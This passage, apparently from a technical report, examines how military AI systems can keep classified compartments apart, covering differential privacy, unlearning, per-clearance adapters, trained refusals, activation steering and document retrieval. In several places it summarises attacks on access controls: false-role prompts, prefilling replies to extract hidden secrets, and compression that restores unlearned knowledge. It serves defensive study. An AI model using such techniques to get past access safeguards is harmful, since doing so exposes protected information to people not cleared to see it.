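A small ε (epsilon) means that the model would probably have come out much the same without the document. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance, often one in 100,000, for cases in which the limit fails. If both are zero, the document has no effect on the model, which is non-interference. But the same is then true of every other document, so the model learns nothing from any of them.

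If a Desk B analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain report was in the training data, studying a model trained with ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 73%, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, so the formal guarantee is weak even for one document.

Engineers obtain the guarantee by limiting how far each example can move the weights in one training step, then adding random noise to the combined movement. The noise hides any single example's contribution, but the model still learns patterns common to thousands of examples.

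The guarantee weakens quickly when several documents concern the same secret. If a training set has 100 reports on an operation, removing each one can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all 100 can change them by a factor of up to e^(100ε). A guarantee of ε = 8 for one report is therefore only a guarantee of ε = 800 for the operation.

| Reports about the operation | ε for all of them together | Largest permitted change in probability |
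|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | about 3,000 times |
| 2 | 16 | about 9 million times |
| 10 | 80 | about 5 × 10³⁴ times |
| 100 | 800 | about 10³⁴⁷ times |

The allowance δ also grows. If it starts at one in 100,000, this simple calculation puts it above 1 with only three reports, and the formula then guarantees no protection. More precise calculations for a specific training method can give better figures. To keep ε = 8 for the whole operation under the simple rule, engineers would need ε = 0.08 for each report, which requires far more noise. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting large groups of records this way would make the model too poor to use.

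In practice, differential privacy protects secrets better than its guarantee suggests. Noor and colleagues trained their four models with ε = 5 and recovered none of the planted secrets in 9,600 attempts. Even secrets repeated 50 times in the training data were not recovered, although the group guarantee for them is a nearly meaningless ε = 250. Noor and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

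On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, differential privacy lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 86% to 74% and Llama 3.2 1B's from 81% to 47%, compared with models whose training limited each example's influence but added no noise. Szep and colleagues also found the method unstable on hospital records, though it reduced one measure of leakage by more than 60%. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that used differential privacy from the start of training, and it too reports a loss of quality. The paper warns that private fine-tuning leaves the original training data exposed. This matters less to the military if the original data is public and all the secrets are added during fine-tuning.

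Differential privacy is therefore most useful when each sensitive fact appears in only one record and the model needs only what the records have in common. With it, a model could learn to recognise damaged runways from thousands of unrelated images with little risk of revealing any one image. It would protect Desk A's operation poorly, because the operation is what Desk A's reports have in common.

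### Removing a document after training

Suppose someone puts a compartment B report into the training data of a model meant for Desk A, and nobody notices until the model is in use. The military calls this accident a spill. Staff would handle a spilled file by deleting the copies. To remove the report's contents from the model, they could try unlearning, which *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) defines as removing chosen knowledge without much harm to the model's other abilities. A common method is a short round of further training that makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text.

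An unlearning method should be judged by comparing the resulting model with one that never saw the report. Wei and colleagues had such a comparison model for each of their models, and used one to test three unlearning methods on passages planted 256 times in the training data. No method matched the comparison model on the targeted passages while leaving the rest intact. All three also damaged the model's memory of similar passages that it was supposed to keep. Passages repeated so often are hard to unlearn, but this side effect would matter after a spill because Desk A may have its own permitted reports on the same region.

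Removed knowledge can also return when someone compresses the model. Engineers often store each weight with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, and a 4-bit format allows only 16 values. If the nearest permitted values are 0.3 and 0.4, a weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3. If unlearning moves that weight to 0.29, it still rounds to 0.3, so compression erases the change. *QUAIL* (2026) found that with standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning. In some settings, over 80% of the removed knowledge came back.

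Khan and Sohel's *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven methods for making a model forget, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Compression to 8 bits did no harm, but compression to 4 bits restored forgotten content. No method combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that knowledge returned modestly with every usual method, and proposes making each change to the weights large enough to survive rounding.

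Newer unlearning methods do better after compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method kept word-for-word memory of a set of books below 1 on a 100-point scale after 4-bit compression. On news articles, compression raised that score by 4.69 points to 5.79, and raised the score for knowledge of their content by 9.43 points to 28.80. A supply clerk cannot compress a model on a military server, but the armed forces might do so to run it on a small computer in the field. They would need to test the compressed version, and a good result would cover only the questions the testers asked.

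Retraining avoids this uncertainty because the spilled report cannot have shaped the new weights. Engineers return to a copy of the weights saved before the report entered the training data, remove the report, and repeat the later training. If the report arrived during fine-tuning, they need to repeat only the fine-tuning, which costs far less than building a frontier model again. If nobody kept an earlier copy, they may have to start from the public model and redo every later stage.

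Until the new model is ready, only people cleared for both compartment B and the model's other material should use the old one, because unlearning does not provide the proof needed to lower its label. Staff also have to find every copy of the old weights, including compressed ones. Retraining does not remove information from the report that appears elsewhere, such as in a summary in another training document or in an answer from the old model that an analyst pasted into a new report.

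## Can a model be built in parts so that each user reaches only the permitted parts?

Yes, this is possible for the documents used in fine-tuning. Engineers can train a separate set of weights on each group of documents and, for each question, load only the sets that the user is cleared for. The other documents then have no effect on the answer, which scrubbing, filtering and differential privacy cannot guarantee. Because each set is trained only on its own group of documents, the model is usually less accurate than one trained on everything. Some designs allow a little leakage to recover the accuracy.

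### Clearance for every training document

Under the all-documents rule of Bhatt and colleagues, only people who may read every document in a model's fine-tuning data may use the model. Its users could therefore look up anything it reveals in those documents. They might use it to combine several documents into a conclusion more sensitive than any single document, but they could do the same, more slowly, by reading the documents themselves.

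To choose training documents under the rule, Bhatt and colleagues draw a graph with a dot for each user and each document, and a line from each user to every document that user may read. A biclique is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user has a line to every document. The rule permits engineers to train a model on the documents in any biclique and give it to the users in that biclique.

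Suppose there are 1,000 Secret documents with no compartment, 200 Top Secret reports in compartment A and 300 in compartment B. All three units may read the Secret documents, so a model for all three has 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 lines, one for each pairing of a unit with a document. A model for Desk A alone could include 1,200 documents, which gives 1,200 lines, and a model for Desk B alone could include 1,300. The largest biclique is therefore the model that all three units share, which contains no Top Secret material. Adding even one compartment A report would exclude the supply unit and Desk B.

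The choice is always between serving more people and covering more documents. Desk A's own model would be the largest only if compartment A held more than 2,000 reports. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that an administrator could instead give some documents more weight than others. If each Top Secret report counted as seven ordinary documents, Desk B's model would score 3,100 and narrowly beat the shared model.

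Finding the largest biclique is hard in a big organisation because no known method is fast in every case. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning uses a shortcut based on the access lists already attached to documents. For each distinct list, a program gathers every document that everyone on the list may read, then adds any other users who may read all of those documents. It keeps the largest result. This finds the largest biclique whenever the users in that biclique match an existing list, as they do for the three units. If the administrator names the users in advance, the program only has to go through the documents once and keep the ones that all those users may read.

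### Non-interference for a trained model

A more flexible system would let each user benefit from everything they may read, instead of only what the whole group may read. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, define what such a system has to achieve. They divide the training data *D* into *m* security domains, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, each of which is a set of data with one access rule. Let *a* be the set of domains that a certain user may access. Let *M*_D(*a*, *x*) be the probabilities that a model trained on *D* gives to all possible answers when that user asks question *x*. The model satisfies non-interference for this user if

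*M*_D(*a*, *x*) = *M*_D′(*a*, *x*)

for every question *x* and every pair of training sets *D* and *D*′ that are identical in all the domains in *a*.

If the condition holds, someone could replace every compartment B report with different text and retrain the system, and Desk A would still get exactly the same probabilities for every answer. The condition also covers where an answer stops, but not how long the server takes to respond, so a system that satisfies it could still have covert channels like those in earlier multilevel computers.

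This definition depends on who is asking, whereas differential privacy treats every user alike. Compartment B's reports must not affect Desk A's answers, but they can affect Desk B's by any amount the engineers choose.

### One expert for each domain

Training a separate model for every possible set of permissions would satisfy the definition. With ten domains, an organisation might need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models, including one for the empty set. Tiwari and colleagues' method needs only ten "experts", one for each domain.

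One approach is to train a model on public data, freeze its weights, and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each domain using only that domain's documents. In a comparison with four other kinds of expert, including full copies of the model, adapters had the fewest weights to train, and their accuracy was at most 0.1% worse than that of the full copies.

When a user asks a question, a program selects the most relevant permitted experts, normally three. It converts the beginning of the user's text into a list of numbers that represents its subject, then compares this list with similar lists for the permitted domains only. Many commercial models also divide their work among experts, but they learn how to choose between them from all the training data. With that method, compartment B's reports could influence which of Desk A's permitted experts answered, and that choice could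 leak information.

This leak is easy to overlook. Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, propose an expert for each combination of job role and NATO security level. Four roles and five levels, counting unclassified, would need 20 experts. Özgür and Uygun would block the experts that a user may not consult, but they do not say how to train the component that chooses among the rest, and they ran no experiments. Even Tiwari and colleagues offer a faster selection method, meant for very large numbers of domains, that seems not to meet their own definition. It clusters the domains in advance using data from all of them, so a change in compartment B's reports could change how the method groups the domains that Desk A may use.

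The last step combines the selected experts' predictions. Each expert calculates probabilities for the next token, and the system averages them, giving more weight to experts that better predicted the text so far. Suppose Desk A's question activates the expert for Secret documents and the one for compartment A, and the compartment A expert gave the preceding text three times the probability that the Secret expert did. The Secret expert then has a weight of 0.25 and the compartment A expert 0.75. If the Secret expert gives "14" a probability of 10% and the compartment A expert gives it 80%, the combined probability is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 80% = 62.5%.

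Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2, using 50 Reddit forums as the domains, and on OPT, using 79 code repositories. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the model's average loss per token, so lower is better. The public version of GPT-2 scored 55.5 on the forums' text, and an unrestricted version fine-tuned on all 50 forums scored 29.8.

For a user with access to all the forums, the experts' perplexity was about 38% lower than the public model's, while the unrestricted model's was 48% lower. The average improvement was smaller, at 11.5%, for a user with access to only one forum, because that forum was often irrelevant to the text. For code, full access gave an improvement of 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, compared with roughly 75% for the unrestricted model.

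The experts added at most 1.9% to the response time, but only because three graphics processors ran the three experts in parallel. Merging the experts' weights removes the need for the extra hardware, but it reduced the improvement on the forums from 38% to 29%. GPT-2 and OPT are old models, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate a frontier model divided this way would be, but the non-interference argument does not depend on model size.

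### DOMBA's compromise

Strict separation keeps a model from learning from what the domains have in common. Desk A's 200 reports may be too few to teach a model how to write an intelligence briefing, but that model can't learn from Desk B's 300 reports, which follow the same format. In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) try to let every user benefit from all the documents while making restricted facts unlikely to appear.

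DOMBA divides the access levels into two halves and trains a submodel on each. Suppose a report in compartment A, which is in the first half, says that a convoy leaves Port Linden. After the words "The convoy leaves Port", the first submodel gives "Linden" a probability of 90%, while the second, which was not trained on the report, gives it 0.01%. Ordinary averaging would produce about 45% and reveal the port. DOMBA instead measures how strongly each submodel favours a token over a typical token, and uses the lower of the two values. "Linden" therefore stays unlikely, but a phrase that both submodels learned, such as a standard heading, stays likely.

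Desk A still needs its own facts, so engineers fine-tune a copy of the second submodel on compartment A's reports. Desk A uses that copy together with the first submodel. Both submodels have learned about Port Linden, but only one has learned compartment B's secrets.

DOMBA mathematically limits exposure, which Segal and colleagues define as how many times more a token stands out in the combined model than in a given submodel. They measure how much a token stands out by dividing its probability by the geometric mean of all the tokens' probabilities. The limit is the square root of a measure of how much the two submodels disagree on average, and no other way of combining them can guarantee a lower one. In the experiments, exposure never exceeded 4.69 with DOMBA but reached 13 billion with ordinary averaging.

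The experiments used film reviews and recipes, with each film or type of dish as an access level. The table gives the perplexity on text the user was allowed to see and the score of an attack meant to distinguish real secrets from false ones. A score of 0.5 again means the attack did no better than chance.

| System | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, films |
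|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.61 | 41.55 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| DOMBA | 16.85 | 42.48 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Separate model for each level | 27.87 | 54.18 | not needed | not needed |

DOMBA was almost as accurate as the unrestricted model and much harder to attack, but it does not satisfy non-interference, because compartment B's reports still affect one of the submodels that answer Desk A. It limits leakage for each token separately, so an attacker's small advantage can build up over a long secret. It also protects only secrets that one of the two submodels was not trained on. If compartments A and B both hold reports on the convoy, Segal and colleagues would put them in the same half of the training data, but the compartments can't be split this way if overlapping subjects link them all. They tested DOMBA on a model with only 117 million weights, and it runs two models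 for every answer.

### Adapters chosen by permission

Most recent work keeps strict separation and tries to make it cheaper. The usual tool is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large table of weights *W*₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

*W* = *W*₀ + *UV*.

If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A typical adapter, in which *U* has 16 columns and *V* has 16 rows, has only 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. A server can therefore keep one large model in memory and switch adapters for each user.

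Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, apply an organisation's existing access rules to a model fine-tuned on its separate data stores. *Permissioned LLMs* also formally defines a "relevant response", which can be used to prove whether a system enforces those rules correctly. *AC-LoRA*, presented at the same 2025 conference, keeps an adapter for each dataset that has its own permissions. It selects adapters based on the user's permissions and the question's similarity to each dataset, and claims strong isolation between datasets. Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues describe a comparable framework in *Secure LLM inference*, published on IBM's site for developers.

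Someone cleared for several compartments needs several adapters, which often work badly together. *SEQR* (2025) warns that switching on every permitted adapter at once can greatly reduce a model's performance. It proposes instead picking the adapter that produces the largest internal values for the question, which avoids training a selector on data from several domains.

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested whether adapters interfere because they change the weights in overlapping directions. They merged two or three adapters into one, either by plain averaging or by averaging the direction of each change separately from its size. The two methods performed about the same. With either one, Llama 3.1 8B answered about 0.5% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly, and Mistral 7B about 1.2%. The angle between two adapters' changes did not predict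 how well the merged adapter would work. The researchers suspect that the interference arises as later layers process the combined effects of earlier ones.

It is hard to tell how much accuracy was lost in merging, because the average benefit of a single adapter on Llama is 1.1 percentage points in one of the paper's tables and 11.8 in another, which covers three subjects.

They also warn that their design does not guarantee privacy, citing a test of whether models with different adapters can be told apart, which scored 0.65, somewhat better than chance. But an adapter is supposed to change the answers when it is switched on, and the test does not show that information escapes from an adapter the server never loaded. The baseline adapter is a more serious weakness because every user shares it, so training it on restricted documents would expose those documents to everyone.

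*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system in which a secret key determines which adapter the model uses. The key is a special token at the start of the prompt. A small neural network, the router, reads the model's internal state at that position and selects one adapter. The model processes text from left to right, so nothing the user writes after the key can change the selection. The router selected the correct adapter in every test and added less than 4% to the response time.

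In an experiment resembling the case of the two desks, Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained separate adapters on European court judgments, Yelp reviews and emails from the energy company Enron. An attacker then tried to pick out names in each collection from a list of candidates. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

| Documents under attack | Court key | Yelp key | Enron key | Wrong key or none |
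|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 29.4% | 7.7% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 6.7% | 28.9% | 6.9% | 5.1% |
| Enron emails | 8.0% | 3.9% | 40.6% | 6.1% |

The attacker did far better with the matching key than with the key to another collection, which gave a success rate between 4% and 10%. The adapter for that other collection had never trained on the documents under attack, so these successes probably came from clues in the surrounding text or from the model's public training.

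The protection is weaker than the last column suggests, because a user without a valid key gets a default adapter trained on copies of the protected documents with the personal details removed. In a separate experiment on the court judgments, a membership inference attack scored 0.63 against such an adapter, compared with 0.69 against the unprotected one. When Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained the default adapter with differential privacy, the score fell to 0.50. A military version could avoid the problem by training the default adapter only on documents that every user may read.

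### Which designs guarantee separation

A design prevents any leakage between units through the model's weights if it meets three conditions. The shared weights must be trained only on material that everyone may read. The system must leave forbidden adapters out of the calculation completely, not just reduce their influence. Forbidden data must not affect which permitted adapters the system uses.

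| Design | Can compartment B's reports affect Desk A's answers? |
|---|---|
| All-documents rule (Bhatt and colleagues) | No. Desk A's model never trained on them. |
| One expert per domain (Tiwari and colleagues) | No, if the selection step uses only permitted domains. |
| Adapter per dataset (*AC-LoRA*) | No, if the system meets all three conditions. |
| Merged adapters (Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues) | No, if the shared baseline adapter contains nothing restricted. |
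| Key-gated adapters (Shaaban and Elmahallawy) | Not while Desk A uses its own key. Yes if it gets the default adapter. |
| Two balanced submodels (Segal and colleagues) | Yes, within a limit. |

All of these answers hold only if the documents are labelled correctly. If a clerk files a compartment B report under compartment A, Desk A's adapter will learn it, and even a system with perfect non-interference will pass it on. Bhatt and colleagues likewise note that organisations have to find and correct mistakes in their access lists.

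### What separation costs

The main drawback of separate experts is that they miss links between domains. Desk A is allowed to read both the Secret fuel tables and the reports in compartment A. A single model trained on both might learn that fuel deliveries rise before a certain kind of operation. If one expert is trained on the tables and another on the reports, neither learns this connection, and averaging their next-token probabilities does not create it.

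Engineers could restore this link by training Desk A's adapter on all 1,200 documents that the desk may read. Bell and LaPadula's rules permit this upward movement, but the Secret documents would also have to go into Desk B's adapter and the supply unit's. An officer cleared for both compartments would need a fourth adapter, trained on all 1,500 documents. With more compartments, the number of adapters would grow towards one per permission set, the arrangement that experts were supposed to avoid. Both desks' adapters would still lack links between compartments A and B, as the rules require.

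Separate adapters are in some ways easier to maintain than a single model. If a spilled report reaches one domain's training data, engineers can delete that domain's adapter and retrain it without touching the others. If an analyst loses access to a compartment, the server stops loading its adapter for that person. Under the all-documents rule, an analyst who loses access to one training document loses the whole model until someone retrains it without that document. Bhatt and colleagues leave handling such changes to future work.

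Replacing the base model is a bigger problem, because each adapter is fitted to the weights it was trained with. A change like the Pentagon's move away from Claude would mean retraining every adapter. Each compartment needs its own adapter, and small compartments may have too few documents to train a good one.

Keys also need protection. Someone who steals Desk A's LOCKET key can use its adapter until an administrator revokes the key. Revoking it requires replacing the key's token and retraining the router, but not changing the adapters. Shaaban and Elmahallawy do not intend the system to prevent misuse by authorised users.

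On a military server, the login software already has the user's label and could load the right adapter before the model receives the question, so the prompt would not need to contain a key. In the version for Llama 3.2 1B, LOCKET's router has about 5 million weights. Its decision depends on only one token, so engineers can test it on the whole vocabulary, but a short program that compares two labels is easier to verify and closer to a traditional reference monitor. Someone who stole an analyst's login could still get in, as on any other network.

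## Can a single model be trained to respect each user's clearance?

Training can make one model refuse most requests that go beyond a user's clearance, but no published method makes it refuse all of them. The model is trained on every unit's documents, and software gives it the user's identity. It should then answer Desk A's question about compartment A and refuse the same question from Desk B. Because the model uses the same weights for every user, only its behaviour protects the secrets, whereas a server with separate adapters never loads weights trained on documents the user isn't cleared to see.

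The simplest approach is to put the access rules in the model's instructions, without extra training. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement because the model may or may not comply. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) measured how often models used software tools that were off limits to the user. Instructions did not reduce the rate to zero for any model, but a program that removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it reduced the rate to zero across all 200 tasks.

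### Fine-tuning on examples labelled by role

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for an imaginary company with 20 roles. Some of the questions came from a public collection, which a program sorted by subject and assigned to roles. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the others to suit each job. Each question had a lowest role allowed to ask it and appeared in four training examples: an answer for that role, an answer for its immediate superior, a refusal for a subordinate or someone in another branch, and a refusal for a role that did not exist.

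Some of the models only decided whether to grant a request, while others wrote the answer or refusal themselves. A small model that only made the decision had the lowest average rate of wrongly granted requests, 18.3%, and wrongly refused 5.5% of permitted requests. The models that wrote their own answers wrongly granted between 24% and 50%, depending on the model and the questions, and wrongly refused between 5% and 23%.

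Some of the rules were arbitrary, which made them hard to learn. For example, the head of human resources was not allowed to ask for the name of Amsterdam's largest train station, because the sorting program reserved that question for the chief executive. But most models wrongly granted even more requests on the questions written for specific jobs, where the rules made more sense.

Most of the errors involved insiders. Large language models trained only to grant or deny access rejected at least 99.7% of requests from roles outside the company. In a separate test, one of these models refused at least 99% of questions on topics banned for everyone. Learning which insider may ask what is much harder, and the military faces this same problem with Desks A and B.

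Almheiri and colleagues also tested one small model against attacks such as a false claim to be the chief executive. The model refused 70% of these requests, and 87% after training on similar attacks. They did not test changing a role after training, though roles in a military unit would change with every new assignment.

### Reasoning about permission before answering

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train a model to write out an access decision before each answer. The server puts the user's permissions in the system prompt, the part of the context that holds the operator's instructions. The model then writes three things in order:

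1. which permission the question requires, along with the permissions for any supplied documents or tools;
2. which permissions the user has;
3. whether they match.

The model first writes whether the user's permission matches, then writes an answer or a refusal. Its next words depend on the words already written, so writing "no match" makes a refusal very likely. The training examples include users with the right permission, the wrong permission and no permission.

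Li and colleagues tested three models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, on five datasets that had between 3 and 1,234 permission labels. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests but lost some accuracy for authorised users. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost between 0.3 and 6.6 percentage points, and Mistral 7B lost as many as 10.3 on one dataset but gained 1.5 on another. These figures include any wrongful refusals, which the main results do not list separately.

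The attack tests used questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Li and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack, including appeals to authority and prompts that another model rewrote until they worked. No attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time when the user had permission for a different subject, but attacks on the smallest model succeeded in up to 9.1% of cases when the user had no permission at all.

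Li and colleagues compared this with SudoLM, which *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) classes among methods that unlock a model's knowledge with a secret password in the prompt. In their version of SudoLM, users with permission for the wrong subject got past the refusal on 79% to 100% of questions without any attack. Users with no permission did so on 4% to 18%. Li and colleagues were testing a rival method, so their version may not show SudoLM at its best, but the results again suggest that it is harder to restrict users to the subjects they have permission for than to block users who have no permission.

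Chain-of-Authorization has a weakness that these tests do not cover. The model judges which permission a question needs from the question's subject, not from the training documents that shape the answer. If the supply clerk asks about the extra fuel deliveries, the model may reasonably class this as a Secret supply question, find that the clerk's permissions match, and then give an explanation it learned from compartment A. The written decision is also sensitive, because a refusal that names compartment A would show Desk B which subjects belong to that compartment. The server would therefore have to hide everything except a plain refusal.

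### Steering the model's internal activations

A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer to the next. Steering means altering these numbers while the model runs, without changing its weights.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a method called AAAC. They first run sample questions for each type of permission through the model and average the activations at a few middle layers. Each average is an "anchor" for that permission. When a new question arrives, the system measures how far its activations are from the user's anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the system pulls the activations *h* towards the permitted anchor *c*ₚ and pushes them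 away from each forbidden anchor *c*ⱼ:

*h*′ = *h* + α(*c*ₚ − *h*) − β Σ(*c*ⱼ − *h*).

The usual settings are α = 0.6 and β = 0.02. With an activation of 10, a permitted anchor of 4 and a single forbidden anchor of 12, the new value is 10 − 3.6 − 0.04 = 6.36.

Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC with 11,000 invented questions for five company departments. Their violation score is based on how often terms reserved for other departments appear in the answers, so it misses secrets given away in other words. The three models scored between 0.5% and 0.9% with AAAC, and between 1.8% and 3.3% with rules in the prompt. The AAAC models were much weaker against attackers who pretended to have another role than on ordinary questions. These attacks succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% when the rules were only in the prompt. The tests covered single questions, not conversations, and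 did not measure wrongful refusals.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later method from several of the same researchers, learns its adjustments through training. It builds on the finding that changing a user's permissions moves the model's activations mainly in a few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method condenses the 4,096 activations at one layer into 32 numbers, adjusts those numbers for the user's permission level, and adds half of the resulting change back to the original activations. Training sets only the condensing step and the adjustments, not the model's own weights.

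The test used medical records placed in the model's context, with four permission levels for each of four hospital jobs. The lowest level allows no details about a patient, the second allows age and symptoms, the third adds the name, and the highest allows everything. The better of Permit's two versions leaked forbidden details in none of its answers with Llama and 2.5% with Qwen2.5 7B. With rules in the prompt instead, the models leaked them in 9.0% and 42.2% of answers, respectively. Sun and colleagues report no separate rate of wrongful refusals, but Llama's answers with Permit contained 81% of the permitted details, the same as with no access control.

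Sun and colleagues also attacked the Llama version with instructions such as asking it to pretend the user was an administrator. It leaked forbidden fields in 1.0% of cases, compared with 14.0% when the rules were in the prompt. Only exact matches counted as leaks, so "in her mid-thirties" would not count as revealing a patient's age. They claim no formal guarantee and recommend Permit as an addition to existing access controls.

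### A test with realistic database permissions

Company roles and medical levels are simple compared with the permissions in a large organisation. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) gave each of 233 databases four roles, with rules about which tables and columns each role could read. A model had to turn a question into a database query or refuse. An ordinary program determined the correct decision by checking the required tables and columns against the rules.

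They compared a single model with the rules in its prompt, a pair of models in which the second checked the first one's query, and a model fine-tuned on permitted and refused requests. The table shows how often each wrongly granted a request on the harder set of databases.

| Design | Short rules (about 2,700 characters) | Medium rules (about 8,000) | Long rules (about 22,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
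| Rules in the prompt | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Separate checking model | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The checker was the safest design with short rules, but it and the fine-tuned model did badly with long ones, which an armed force with many compartments would have. The fine-tuned model was also working with databases unlike those in its training data. Its overall score for correct decisions was 0.93 out of 1 on the kind it had trained on but only 0.66 on the harder set.

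Klisura and colleagues do not report wrongful refusals separately, but their recall scores allow an estimate if "recall" means the share of permitted requests that the system allowed. Only that meaning makes their other scores consistent with the leakage rates. The checker would then have wrongly refused about 3% to 6% of permitted requests, and the single prompted model 8% to 31%. The fine-tuned model's scores are too inconsistent to estimate its rate.

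This test had no attackers, so all the leaks came from ordinary questions. A small model sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway. Li and colleagues' attack tests would have missed this kind of failure, because they counted any reply containing "Sorry" as a refusal.

### What a small error rate means in practice

A shared model that wrongly answers 1% of forbidden requests will disclose protected information about 100 times if users make 10,000 such requests. Maven has more than 100,000 users, so it would reach that number if one user in ten made a single forbidden request. The next table applies the same arithmetic to some of the published rates. The tests differed too much for the table to be used to rank the methods.

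| Method and test | Reported rate | Expected failures in 10,000 forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|
| Role-aware model, best average (Almheiri and colleagues) | 18.3% | 1,830 |
| Chain-of-Authorization, Llama, wrong permission, no attack (Li and colleagues) | 0.14% | 14 |
| AAAC, Llama, false role (Zhang and colleagues) | 9.3% | 930 |
| Permit, Llama, attack prompts (Sun and colleagues) | 1.0% | 100 |

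A determined user can also keep rephrasing a request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better.

A system can still make such errors after a perfect test result. Permit's test had about 300 questions for each permission level, and a system that leaked on 1% of questions would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 without a leak. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 questions without a leak. The result would apply only to questions like those in the test.

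### Where these methods are useful

Trained refusals and steering can make finer distinctions than separate adapters. Permit can often hide the patient's name in a medical record from one user and show it to another, which an adapter trained on that record cannot do for users who share it. A single model can also learn links between domains that separate experts miss. Engineers maintain only one large model, and with AAAC they could add a permission by calculating a new anchor instead of training another adapter.

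The main objection is that the forbidden information remains in the weights. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use facts they denied knowing, then recovered many of those facts. One of the most effective techniques was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. Someone able to do this with Chain-of-Authorization might write a false approval. Li and colleagues tested the opposite by inserting false grounds for refusal, which raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. A server can stop users from writing the model's replies, but anyone who copies the weights from a computer in the field can get around that restriction.

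However well the model refuses, its weights also keep the label (Top Secret, {A, B}), and the system does not satisfy non-interference. Even harmless answers can contain traces of a secret, as *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found for secrets in a model's context.

All of these methods depend on knowing who the user is, which the model cannot establish from a conversation. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, prompts that claimed a higher role led Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose a forbidden tool 96% of the time when nothing filtered its tools. The login system therefore has to verify the user and supply the user's clearance label. Baracaldo recommends that ordinary software outside the model make such checks by fixed rules. But the model reads even a genuine label in the prompt as more text, and a user can type a false label after it.

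Baracaldo considers a fine-tuned model one layer of defence that needs others around it. For the two desks, separate adapters could keep the compartments apart, and trained refusals could enforce need-to-know among Desk A's analysts. If a refusal failed, a Desk A analyst might see a compartment A report that their current work did not require, but nobody at Desk B would see it.

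## Does looking up classified documents, instead of training on them, prevent leaks?

Looking documents up keeps them out of the model's weights, and a filter can stop forbidden documents from reaching the model. This blocks the most obvious way for Desk A's reports to leak to Desk B, if the labels are correct and everyone who reads an answer is also allowed to read the documents it draws on. However, a search can't give the model every skill it might learn by training on secret reports and images.

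### What suppliers build for US agencies

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the small group of companies that do this work for US defence and intelligence agencies. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at CSIS, told German that the agencies face "a Catch-22" because a model can't do its job unless they give it enough secrets, but then it contains too much secret information.

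Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, runs Unstructured, one of the suppliers. He said that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window". In his example, an analyst who works on Iraq should not be reading spies' reports on Chinese military technology. With such an assistant, the analyst could ask for the real names of the agency's sources in part of Asia.

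The suppliers' solution is to keep classified documents in a searchable library and use a commercial model only to read what the search finds. Unstructured converts files, including some in unusual classified formats, into searchable text. Arize AI sells tools for testing such systems and finding their errors. Staff use Ask Sage to question approved models about their own restricted data, and 14,000 teams in 27 government agencies subscribe to it.

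In German's example, the Iraq analyst asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library that holds only documents for her work, then passes the relevant reports to a model on secure servers. It could not answer a question about secret Chinese technology, because that information is in neither her library nor the model's training data. German's account relies heavily on companies that sell these systems and gives no measured leakage rates.

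### One question from Desk A

The preparation starts before anyone asks a question. A program splits each document into short passages, gives every passage the document's label, and converts its text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **q** and **d**:

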